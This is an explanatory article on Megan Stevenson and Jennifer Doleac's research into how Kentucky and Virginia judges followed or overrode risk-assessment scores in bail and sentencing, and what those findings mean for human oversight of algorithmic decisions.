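# Megan Stevenson's findings in debates over human oversight of algorithmic decisions

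## What Stevenson found when judges could override risk scores

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor at the University of Virginia, uses statistics to evaluate criminal law, mostly bail, pretrial detention and sentencing. She measured what judges in Kentucky and Virginia did when the state gave them algorithmic predictions about defendants that they were free to disregard.

Stevenson's results are discussed well beyond criminal law because many rules for automated decisions depend on human oversight, also called keeping a human in the loop. Human oversight means that a person can review and change an individual algorithmic output before it takes effect, in the hope that they will catch the algorithm's errors. Whether people do catch them is hard to observe in most settings. Courts are unusually well suited to studying this because some have used simple algorithms for decades, and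 Virginia records both the algorithm's output and the sentence that followed.

The algorithms in question are risk assessments, statistical tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Most amount to a weighted checklist. Developers go through old court and police records, find which facts about a person went along with later arrests or convictions, and give each fact a number of points. The total is the risk score. In Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier spells behind bars as an adult add only nine. (Jennifer Doleac, an economist then at Texas A&M University, is Stevenson's coauthor on all the Virginia work.)

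A risk score is a prediction, and a legislature or commission decides what judges are advised to do with it. It picks cutoffs and attaches a recommended action to each range of scores, such as release for low-risk defendants. These recommendations are policy choices, so officials can change them without changing the scores. In 2004, Virginia raised its low-risk cutoff by three points, so it now recommended leniency for some people whose scores had not changed.

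Judges keep the final say almost everywhere. One reason is that sentencing has purposes besides preventing future crime, such as retribution and rehabilitation, that a risk score doesn't measure. In a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) see good reason to let judges depart from one-size-fits-all scores. A departure is called an override, whether the judge is harsher or more lenient than the recommendation.

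### Kentucky

Kentucky courts had some form of risk assessment from the 1970s, but judges used it inconsistently. In 2011 the legislature made it a mandatory part of every bail decision. The same law made immediate release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, though judges could override it.

If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen from 63% to 100%. Instead, it rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it had dropped below its pre-reform level. All these figures come from the 2018 brief; Stevenson had published the underlying study in the *Minnesota Law Review* the same year.

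The Intercept (2020) reported a larger figure from that study, a 13-point increase in people released without having to post bail in the months after the change. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. The 13-point figure measures what judges ordered, while the four-point figure measures whether defendants got out of jail. A defendant who would have paid a small bail anyway, and now has none to pay, adds to the first figure but not the second. The four-point figure is therefore the relevant one for judging whether the reform got more people out of jail.

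Kentucky judges varied widely around the statewide average. Some granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others to almost none. The median judge granted it to 37% (unrelated to the 37 points above), overruling the default about two thirds of the time. A defendant's chances of release without money bail therefore depended heavily on the judge, which a standardized score should make less likely.

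The brief makes a simple before-and-after comparison for a whole state, which can pick up the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The four-point difference is therefore somewhat uncertain. The finding that judges routinely overrode the default is much less affected, because it comes from counting their decisions.

Albright later studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations changed but the predictions judges received stayed the same. Using this difference, Albright found that the recommendations themselves affected what judges decided. Kentucky's judges did respond to the default, but far less than the legislature had intended.

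### Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders

Virginia adopted risk assessment because of a budget problem. In 1994 it abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened terms for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature asked a new sentencing commission to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders who posed the least risk and divert them from jail or prison. After a pilot in six court circuits, the risk assessment tool went statewide in July 2002. It was the first in the country to form part of a state's sentencing guidelines, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*.

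After a conviction for a drug, larceny or fraud offense, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a set of worksheets. The cover sheet showed the sentence range that the guidelines recommended and, beneath it, a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". They ticked the box if the defendant scored below the cutoff. A ticked box recommended diversion, a lighter sanction than the guidelines would otherwise suggest, such as probation instead of jail or a short jail term instead of prison. People with a past or present violent conviction were not eligible. The judge could find the raw score in the worksheets, but it was only a ranking, not a probability of reoffending.

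Virginia judges had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines. When a defendant was recommended for diversion, both diversion and the original jail or prison term complied with the guidelines. Judges could therefore reject the recommendation without explaining why, which may have limited its influence.

In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges followed only 44% of diversion recommendations. Judges varied much as they did in Kentucky. According to the 2018 brief, the strictest diverted around 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%. Some judges may have wanted to divert more people but lacked treatment programs or other alternatives to send them to, though diversion rates were also low in many of the most populous counties.

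"Judges" is shorthand for the several people who influence a sentence, as the working paper acknowledges. About 2% of felony convictions came from jury trials and 10% from trials before a judge alone. The rest were guilty pleas, and a plea agreement can fix the exact sentence. The prosecutor could see the risk score while bargaining. A judge could reject the deal, but then had to hand the case to a colleague. Both sides consider what the judge will accept when they bargain, so the judge's preferences still matter. But some of what appears in the data as a judge's override must have been a prosecutor's offer that the judge let stand. Officials also skipped the risk assessment in some eligible cases, and the sentencing commission's staff said this happened more often when the parties had already agreed on a sentence. This makes it harder to draw lessons about keeping a human in the loop, because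 several people were involved and the judge, who had formal authority, did not always make the decision.

#### The comparison at the cutoff

Stevenson and Doleac used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the tick affected sentences. They compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. These defendants are much alike in record, age and offense, and differ mainly in whether their cover sheet has a tick. If their sentences differ sharply, the tick is the likely cause.

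The comparison would fail if officials adjusted the points to get favored defendants below the cutoff. The authors looked for signs of this, such as an unusual number of scores just below the cutoff or a sudden change there in defendants' age, race or prior convictions, and found none.

In the working paper, defendants just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. A revised version appeared in a journal five years later. In its supplement, *Online Appendix*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) again estimated that sentences were about 23% shorter, a difference of 1.75 months against an average sentence of just under 11 months.

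#### The comparison before and after

To test whether the policy as a whole reduced incarceration, which a gap at the cutoff cannot show, the authors compared eligible defendants before and after July 2002 and did the same for defendants the tool did not cover. If sentences had drifted across Virginia for some unrelated reason, both groups should show it. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's therefore gives an estimate of the tool's effect, a method called difference-in-differences.

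Risk scores had almost no net effect on sentencing when judges could override them. The working paper reported no net change in either the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences. The appendix to the journal version, which covers 64,675 cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004, gives an estimated increase in incarceration of one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error is narrow enough to exclude a fall of much more than about half a point. In the 2018 brief, the raw diversion rate went from 34% of eligible offenders to 33%, and the raw incarceration rate went from 81% to 82%. The program clearly failed at its purpose, which was to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison.

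#### How both can be true

The two results are compatible because the cutoff comparison measures the gap between two groups, while the before-and-after comparison measures the average across both. Suppose 80% of eligible defendants went to jail or prison before the tool was introduced, and afterwards 77% of low scorers and 83% of high scorers did. If the groups are the same size, the gap between them is six points, but the overall rate is still 80%.

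Stevenson and Doleac had no risk scores for eligible defendants sentenced before the tool's statewide adoption, so they reconstructed approximate scores from age, gender, offense and criminal record. In the working paper, they report that after adoption, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. In the journal appendix, they report that the link between predicted risk and sentence length became roughly 30% steeper.

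The harsher treatment of high scorers is surprising because the tool could only recommend leniency, and the rules had not changed for people above the cutoff. Judges and prosecutors apparently took an unticked box as a reason to be tougher, and high scorers' losses offset low scorers' gains.

#### Crime

The policy did not detectably reduce crime, though it could have done so with the same number of people behind bars if they had been a riskier group. In the working paper, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, a small but statistically significant increase. In the journal appendix, the increase is 0.8 points and no longer significant. Most other measures show small increases that could be chance, although new convictions within three years of release show a clearer rise of 1.6 points. The results vary too much by measure to conclude that the tool caused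 crime, but they offer very little evidence of a meaningful reduction. The abstract of the journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), reports no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

Part of the reason may be that the tool predicted reoffending only slightly better than chance. Given one person who went on to reoffend and one who did not, Virginia's score ranked the reoffender as riskier 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs, and it reached only 59%, so the weak predictions were due more to the difficulty of telling apart people with similar low-level records than to Virginia's checklist. They also found no evidence that longer terms for high scorers had made those people more likely to reoffend. The explanation they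 stress most is that judges' overrides were not random and favored defendants under 23, a group with high scores. According to the 2024 abstract, strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

The score's limited influence also faded. According to the working paper, use of the tool appeared to decline over time, which the authors read as a sign that judges did not find it useful. That is plausible, though the decline could have had other causes. Kentucky's reversal is similar enough that a study of only the first few months after adoption would probably overstate a risk assessment's long-run effects.

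### The sex-offender tool

Virginia's risk assessment for sex offenders produced a stranger result. It went statewide in July 2001, a year before the nonviolent tool. Unlike that tool, it could, on paper, only lengthen sentences. Offenders whose scores passed one of three cutoffs had the upper limit of their recommended sentence raised by 50%, 100% or 300%, while low scorers got no reduction.

In the working paper, sex offenders just above the first cutoff were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. Yet after the tool was introduced, the overall incarceration rate for people convicted of rape, a group the commission had singled out for harsher treatment, fell by five percentage points relative to other defendants, and their sentences shortened by about 24%.

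Sentences fell only for rape. In the symposium essay *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply. They attribute the difference to the sentencing guidelines, in which the state had also raised the bottom of the recommended range for sexual assault, making it harder for judges to be lenient.

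They attribute the fall to the political cover that a low risk score gives judges. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face public fury, while one who needlessly keeps a harmless person in prison will seldom hear about it. Virginia's judges depend on the legislature for reappointment every eight years, so this asymmetry pushes them towards severity. A low score gives them a second opinion to point to if someone they release commits a crime. In the working paper they call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in American political attack ads in the 1980s.

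The evidence that low scores gave judges political cover for leniency is indirect. Several judges volunteered the idea in interviews. The main rival explanation, that the scores taught judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, fits poorly with a tool that ranked offenders against each other and gave no reoffending rates. But the study did not test the mechanism, and sex offenders made up only 3% of the cases. The working paper judged political cover the explanation most consistent with the evidence, while the 2023 essay calls it only "one potential explanation". The tool for nonviolent offenders gave judges the same kind of cover and explicitly recommended leniency for low scorers, yet average sentences did not fall. It is plausible that cover matters more to a judge in a rape case than in a larceny case because the backlash would be much worse, but the Virginia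 data do not settle this.

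## Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Virginia's judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for diversion, which could have several explanations. Researchers have described three habits that distort how people use algorithmic advice. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it predicts better than people do. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the advice only when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes.

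A judge with none of these habits might still have aims the score doesn't measure, such as leniency towards people who seem less culpable. Economists call these alternative objectives. The difference matters for human oversight because a judge who defers too readily will miss the algorithm's errors, while one who adheres selectively may add new ones.

### Which defendants received overrides

In their working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same risk score and the same guideline sentence, and tested what else predicted diversion. If judges had looked only at the score and the guidelines, age and race would not have predicted diversion among these defendants. Stevenson and Doleac ran the test separately for low-risk defendants, who scored below the cutoff, and higher-risk defendants, of whom judges diverted only 16%.

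Age made the largest difference. In both groups, defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. That is a big gap in the higher-risk group, where diversion was rare. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. They diverted Black defendants about three percentage points less often than white defendants in the higher-risk group, but the racial difference in the low-risk group was not statistically significant.

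Holding the score constant complicates the age result because youth adds points. A 21-year-old with the same score as a 40-year-old will usually have fewer points from other sources, such as past convictions, so some of the apparent leniency towards youth could be leniency towards a short record. Holding the guideline sentence constant should remove much of this problem, though perhaps not all, because that sentence also reflects the offense and the record.

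The study also tested whether judges were correcting the tool's mistakes, by checking whether a machine-learning risk score built for the study predicted overrides. The score did not predict them, so there is no sign that judges were picking up risk the official checklist had missed.

This test is weaker than it looks because the alternative score drew on the same kind of court records as the official one and predicted reoffending hardly any better. Judges also learn things that never enter those records. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), gives the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo. If a judge diverted someone because of evident remorse, the alternative score could not have reflected that remorse.

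Another analysis of Virginia sentences is consistent with judges having this kind of knowledge. According to Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, about work by the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho, about 14% of the low-risk offenders whom judges diverted reoffended, compared with almost 26% of those they jailed. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. But the same gap would appear if judges had correctly identified and jailed the riskier people among the low scorers.

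The appendix to the journal version repeats the override test with sentence length in place of diversion. Here Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants sentenced by the same judge, since a racial gap could otherwise arise if Black defendants came before strict judges more often. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's, and Black defendants' were about 13% longer than those of other defendants. The racial gap was about 27% when Stevenson and Doleac held only the risk score constant, so the guidelines and the choice of judge account for much of it, but not all.

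### Automation bias

The best-known demonstration of automation bias is Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task had to watch gauges and respond to events. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students took it, even though the gauges contradicted the aid.

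Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations, which is strong evidence that they did not defer to the algorithm wholesale. If they had behaved like these students, they would have accepted nearly every recommendation.

The rejections are weaker evidence that judges checked the recommendations well. The experimenters knew which of the aid's instructions were wrong, so they could count how many the students caught. Nobody can do this for Virginia's recommendations, because a person rated low-risk may reoffend even if the rating was sound. A judge could reject most recommendations and still accept the ones that most needed checking.

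The jump at the cutoff is the best evidence of some undue deference by Virginia judges. Defendants one point apart on the risk score differ very little in risk, yet a tick in the box noticeably lowered the chance of jail or prison. However, the tick also widened the range of sentences that complied with the guidelines, so judges who responded to it may have been respecting state policy rather than trusting an algorithm. This is more plausible because Albright found that recommendations influenced Kentucky judges even when the predictions stayed the same.

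### Algorithm aversion

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In a series of experiments, participants chose whether to stake a bonus on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. One task was to predict how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

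Algorithm aversion would lead judges to use a risk score little, and less as they saw it fail. Judges in Virginia did use the tool little, and less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found the largest jump in sentences at the cutoff in the tool's first two years, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. They also cite a survey in which only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38% said they relied primarily on judicial experience.

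Judges also hear about failed diversions far more often than about needless jail terms, so they would tend to see recommendations for leniency as unreliable, whether or not they are.

Still, "aversion" implies that people are rejecting advice better than their own judgment, and nobody has shown that judges in Virginia did this. The tool was only slightly better than chance, and Stevenson and Doleac could not tell whether it gave judges information they lacked, so ignoring it may have been sensible. The decline could also have happened because the training and attention that accompanied the launch ended.

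A follow-up study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, gives another reason to doubt that Virginia's judges were showing the reluctance seen in the laboratory. It reported that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Virginia's judges could depart from the recommendation as far as the law allowed, yet they usually didn't follow it.

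The age pattern is compatible with algorithm aversion. General distrust of a score gives a judge no reason to favor young defendants, but a judge who never looks at the score will sentence as they always have. If they have always been lenient with young people, the data will show overrides in favor of the young. Aversion could therefore help explain why overrides were so common, but not why they favored young defendants.

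### Selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc set out this idea in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first of these experiments to test for selective adherence, which had 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference.

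A later repeat of the experiment with 1,345 civil servants found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used a discriminatory algorithm when investigating families for fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. None of the three experiments found automation bias, defined as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The original evidence for selective adherence is therefore mixed, and it suggests that the habit depends on what officials have recently learned about discrimination.

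If judges adhere selectively by race, court data should show them accepting recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same score. Only the low-risk group had a recommendation to accept or reject, so that is the natural place to look. The working paper found no significant difference there, but the abstract of another draft by Stevenson and Doleac reports that judges followed these recommendations more often for white defendants. Ho found the same in more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. According to Tulane University, Black offenders missed out on probation 6% more often than similar white offenders and served jail terms averaging a month longer. A sample that large can reveal differences a smaller one would miss, so there probably was a racial gap among low-risk defendants, though not a large one.

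Even a definite gap would not prove selective adherence, because Virginia's judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had risk scores, and the gap could be a continuation of that disparity. The better test is whether judges responded to the tool differently by race. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable change in statewide racial disparities after the tool's adoption. But among the half of judges whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because these judges gave more lenient overrides to high-scoring white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac call this result a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, since judges who respond strongly to a risk score may differ from others in many ways.

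Research elsewhere shows that human discretion can make an algorithm's racial disparities larger or smaller. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, summarizes Albright's evidence that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Pruss also describes a study of child welfare workers in Pennsylvania who use a risk algorithm to help screen calls about possible neglect. By looking at the whole case and allowing for the algorithm's limitations, these workers narrowed the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced.

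Selective adherence fits the age pattern poorly. Someone who stereotyped young offenders as dangerous would readily accept their high scores, but judges did the reverse. Selective adherence could still explain this if judges believe young people will grow out of crime and ignore scores that conflict with that belief. But unless researchers measure what judges believed before they saw the score, the concept can fit almost any pattern.

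### One override, several explanations

Suppose a 21-year-old is convicted of larceny. The guidelines recommend six months in jail, and the risk score is one point above the cutoff, so the box for diversion is left unticked. The judge orders probation anyway. This would count as a lenient override for a young defendant in the Virginia data, but the judge could have had different reasons for it.

Perhaps the judge distrusts risk scores and never looked at this one. If the judge's sentences in other cases don't change at the cutoff, the tick probably has little influence on them. A better test would be to withhold the score in randomly chosen cases and see whether the judge's sentences differ. To call this indifference algorithm aversion, researchers would also need to show that the score predicts better than the judge does.

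A judge may accept high risk scores for defendants who match the judge's idea of a criminal, but override the score of a defendant who doesn't, for example one who is white and came to court with both parents. To test for this selective adherence, researchers could give judges the same case file with only the defendant's name or race changed, and see whether they accept the score for one version and override it for the other.

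The judge may also agree that the defendant is likely to reoffend, but think that a 21-year-old is less to blame than an older person, or that jail would do more lasting damage at that age. Asking judges to record their own risk estimate before sentencing would help to identify this kind of alternative objective. If a judge's estimate is as high as the score implies and they still order probation, they are not disagreeing about risk.

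If the judge's estimate is lower than the checklist's, the judge may know something the checklist leaves out, or may be wrong. Researchers could test this by checking whether the people judges diverted on this basis reoffended less than others with the same score.

A Virginia judge who sentences someone above the cutoff to probation would normally have to give a written reason, because the sentence would fall outside the guidelines. These reasons would be worth studying, but a judge can write "youth" for any of the motives above, and the sentence may have come from a plea agreement. Stevenson and Doleac favor alternative objectives as the explanation mainly because the pattern matches a long legal tradition of leniency towards the young, though whether such leniency is an error is a separate dispute.

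### When people don't use the tool

In all these accounts, the person has at least looked at the algorithm's output. Stevenson's most recent experiment on the subject ran into problems before that stage. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy et al., 2026), Stevenson and her coauthors gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, and most of their cases end in plea bargains, so it helps to know what sentence a client is likely to face.

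The project probably began about a decade earlier. *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on the criminal defense blog Simple Justice, included a request for partner offices from a colleague of Stevenson's. The colleague described software that would estimate the range of likely outcomes from facts such as the offense and criminal history. The plan was to choose at random which defenders received the software first, so that the study could show, for example, whether inexperienced lawyers negotiated better deals with it.

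The defense lawyers had expressed strong interest in the software beforehand, but they used it so little that Abrams and colleagues could not estimate its effect on sentences. Yet when the researchers gave the lawyers a prediction quiz, the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

Interviews suggested several reasons. The lawyers had settled ways of working and doubted the software would help enough to justify changing them. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had about a case, even though it was more accurate without that information. Ethical questions about how the algorithm should work put others off. Distrust of a more accurate algorithm is close to algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's sense, unlike reluctance to change a routine.

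These lawyers were advocates rather than overseers, so they had no duty to review the algorithm's output, and no decision about a client took effect through it. Lawyers who ignored it lost some information but did not remove a safeguard. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether busy lawyers will use an optional tool, but little evidence about whether an official who has to approve an algorithm's output will catch its mistakes.

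Professionals' survey answers about algorithms can differ sharply from how they behave. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, ran three experiments with 1,019 police officers, lawyers, judges and others with legal experience. When forecasting whether someone would reoffend, participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When choosing a sentence, they gave it about the same weight as a judge's advice, though less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's. Yet when asked directly, they expressed skepticism about algorithms.

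The public defenders did the opposite, expressing interest in the software but then not using it. One likely reason is that survey respondents see the advice and must answer at once, while a lawyer with a full caseload must remember to open the software and decide that the result is worth the time. Low use in practice may therefore have little to do with trust in algorithms.

Pruss makes this argument about Pennsylvania, where judges were supposed to start consulting a new sentencing risk assessment in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 people in the state's criminal justice system, including 15 judges, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Even firm supporters of risk assessment criticized the tool, so general hostility to algorithms was not the main problem.

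Pruss traces the neglect to three organizational causes. The tool was meant to flag defendants for whom a judge should consider ordering a pre-sentence report, a background investigation by probation staff, but counties already had their own customs about when to order these reports. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had also removed the most controversial parts of the tool, including a display of how a defendant's score compared with other people's. Judges now saw only the words "Additional Information" for people with low or high scores and "NA" for everyone else. The commission had also communicated poorly with judges about the tool.

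The redesign alone makes distrust by individual judges an unlikely explanation, because a judge who saw "Additional Information" could not tell from those words whether the defendant had scored as low or high risk.

Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached took part, and those who did were probably more familiar with risk assessment than most. Such a sample would tend to overstate use of the tool, which strengthens the finding that judges ignored it. The sentencing commission's own early analysis also found no effect on sentences. It is harder to tell from the interviews how much each organizational cause contributed, because all three were present at once.

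Organizational causes could also explain some of Virginia's low compliance. Judges there could reject a recommendation for diversion without giving a reason, and some had few treatment programs to send people to. Such a judge might trust the risk score completely and still order jail. Dietvorst (2024), in *People’s Performance Goals Shape Their Use of Predictive Algorithms*, argues that people decide whether to use an algorithm mainly by how well they expect it to perform. That may be true of someone choosing between two forecasts, but a better forecast would not help a judge who has no treatment program available for a defendant.

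## Whether the judges' overrides were mistakes

Whether an override is a mistake depends on the goal. Economists who study judges have usually assumed that the goal is to detain the people most likely to commit crimes or miss court, and judges do badly by that standard.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues produced the best-known evidence in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated the results of letting it decide whom to detain. Crime could have fallen by up to 24% with no more people in jail, because the model would detain risky people whom judges released and release safer people whom judges detained. In a 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues attributed much of the problem to judges treating irrelevant details as informative.

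Stevenson and Doleac dispute how many of these decisions were errors. If a judge releases a 19-year-old with a high risk score, the simulation counts this as a bad prediction, but the judge may have known the odds and thought that jail would do someone that age more harm than good. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so part of a simulated algorithm's advantage comes from locking up more young people. If judges are unwilling to do that, part of the 24% was never achievable. Stevenson and Doleac expect the same reluctance in bail decisions, even though prevention is the only official reason to detain someone before trial.

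This argument concerns how to interpret the simulation, and Stevenson and Doleac did not rerun it to see how much of the gain depends on age. Kleinberg and colleagues had also seen the general problem, and in their working paper they stress the need to specify everything a decision-maker might care about before comparing that person's choices with an algorithm's.

Following a score can also be a mistake. *Breaking open the “black box”* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2018) summarizes an article by Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin on how risk scores treat youth. A judge who doesn't know that youth raises the score may take a high score as a sign of bad character and punish someone more harshly for being young. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29% were "very familiar" with their state's tool, and 22% were at best slightly familiar.

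### What full compliance would have done in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance, in which Virginia's judges always followed the tool's recommendation. In the simulation, every defendant below the cutoff avoids jail and prison. The tool recommended no specific sentence for people above the cutoff, so the researchers trained a statistical model on real sentences and used it to predict each high scorer's sentence from only the risk score and the guideline sentence. Two people with the same score and guideline sentence therefore receive the same punishment, whatever their age, sex or race. Defendants who never received a score keep their real sentences.

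In this simulation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rises by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grow by roughly half. When real judges had the tool, the relative increases were only four points and 12%. By using their discretion, judges therefore spared young defendants about three quarters of the simulated increase in incarceration.

The result on race is much less robust. In the working paper, full compliance raises incarceration of Black defendants by almost four points relative to white defendants. But the increase shrinks and loses statistical significance if low scorers who were facing prison get a short jail term instead of going free. In the appendix to the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac try four definitions of compliance. Their estimates of the change in the racial gap in incarceration range from a fall of about two points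 to a rise of about three, and none is significant at the 5% level. For young defendants, all four definitions give a clear increase of between 8 and 16 points.

Black defendants and young defendants both have high scores, but the effects differ because judges treated the two groups differently without the tool. Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly, so following the score would have changed less. They were lenient with young defendants, and following the score would have ended much of that leniency. The racial result also depends on how far apart the policy sets the punishments for low and high scorers, which is for the legislature to choose.

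Overall incarceration falls by between 7 and 19 points in three of the four versions and rises by about five points in the fourth. The fourth version gives high scorers the average sentence for people like them. Averaging probation with prison terms gives a sentence above zero, so everyone above the cutoff goes to jail, and low scorers facing prison do too. The averaging therefore probably explains the increase. Stevenson and Doleac conclude in their 2024 article that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

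Whether the overrides were mistakes depends on which values matter more. Someone who mainly wants fewer people behind bars has good reason to prefer full compliance, while the judges' decisions make more sense to someone who thinks a 20-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same theft. These two people could agree on every number in the simulation and still disagree about the policy, so the simulation can't prove that either the judges or the legislature erred.

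Stevenson and Doleac also did not estimate how full compliance would have affected crime, because they thought it too speculative to infer what jailed defendants would have done if free. The number of additional crimes resulting from the judges' leniency is therefore unknown. The simulation also does not account for changes in prosecutors' behavior. A prosecutor who knew that a low score guaranteed probation might have charged cases differently or offered different deals.

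### Harsh overrides

Mercy towards the young can't explain most of Virginia's overrides, because most were harsh. In Stevenson and Doleac's sample, judges refused diversion to about 2,200 people below the cutoff and granted it to about 1,200 people above it. Some harsh overrides may reflect another legitimate goal, such as retribution for a crime the judge thought especially bad. But the evidence that judges had other goals is mostly about leniency, and it is weaker for the harsh overrides, which kept the program from emptying prison beds.

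Many judges may have lacked adequate alternatives to prison. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan analyzed Virginia's sentencing data and surveyed its judges to find out why they used the tool so inconsistently. Strong majorities agreed that the risk of reoffending should count when sentencing eligible offenders and said that the alternatives to imprisonment in their area were inadequate at best. Garrett and Monahan see this shortage of treatment and other alternatives as an important reason for the low use of diversion. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit, adds that some judges said they had no training in the tool.

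Adding programs would fix such a shortage, but a better algorithm or a stricter rule wouldn't help much. However, the shortage can't fully explain the overrides, because ordinary probation also counted as diversion. Judges also have an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't fault them.

### Bail judges with a single legal goal

The best evidence that overrides are often mistakes comes from a setting where the law gives judges only one goal. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges there must release most defendants while minimizing pretrial misconduct, which means missed court dates or rearrest before the case ends. They may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on that risk. A points-based algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest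 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what share would have committed misconduct if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A simple count of misconduct would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so take on riskier ones. With the rate held fixed, a judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by disagreeing with it about which people to release, not how many.

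Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that the court's schedule assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score, so their results are close to what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing that whole group. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the whole group had been released.

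They found that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is wide. Among the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have, which suggests that the people in jail were, if anything, slightly safer than the people outside. That difference is within the margin of error, but it is a poor result for a system meant to detain dangerous people.

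The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They did not override it less often than the other judges did, and they had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations. A career in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Both groups used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither is very informative about risk, and they gave too little weight to warnings that were informative. They relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often ordered supervision, or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance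 to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

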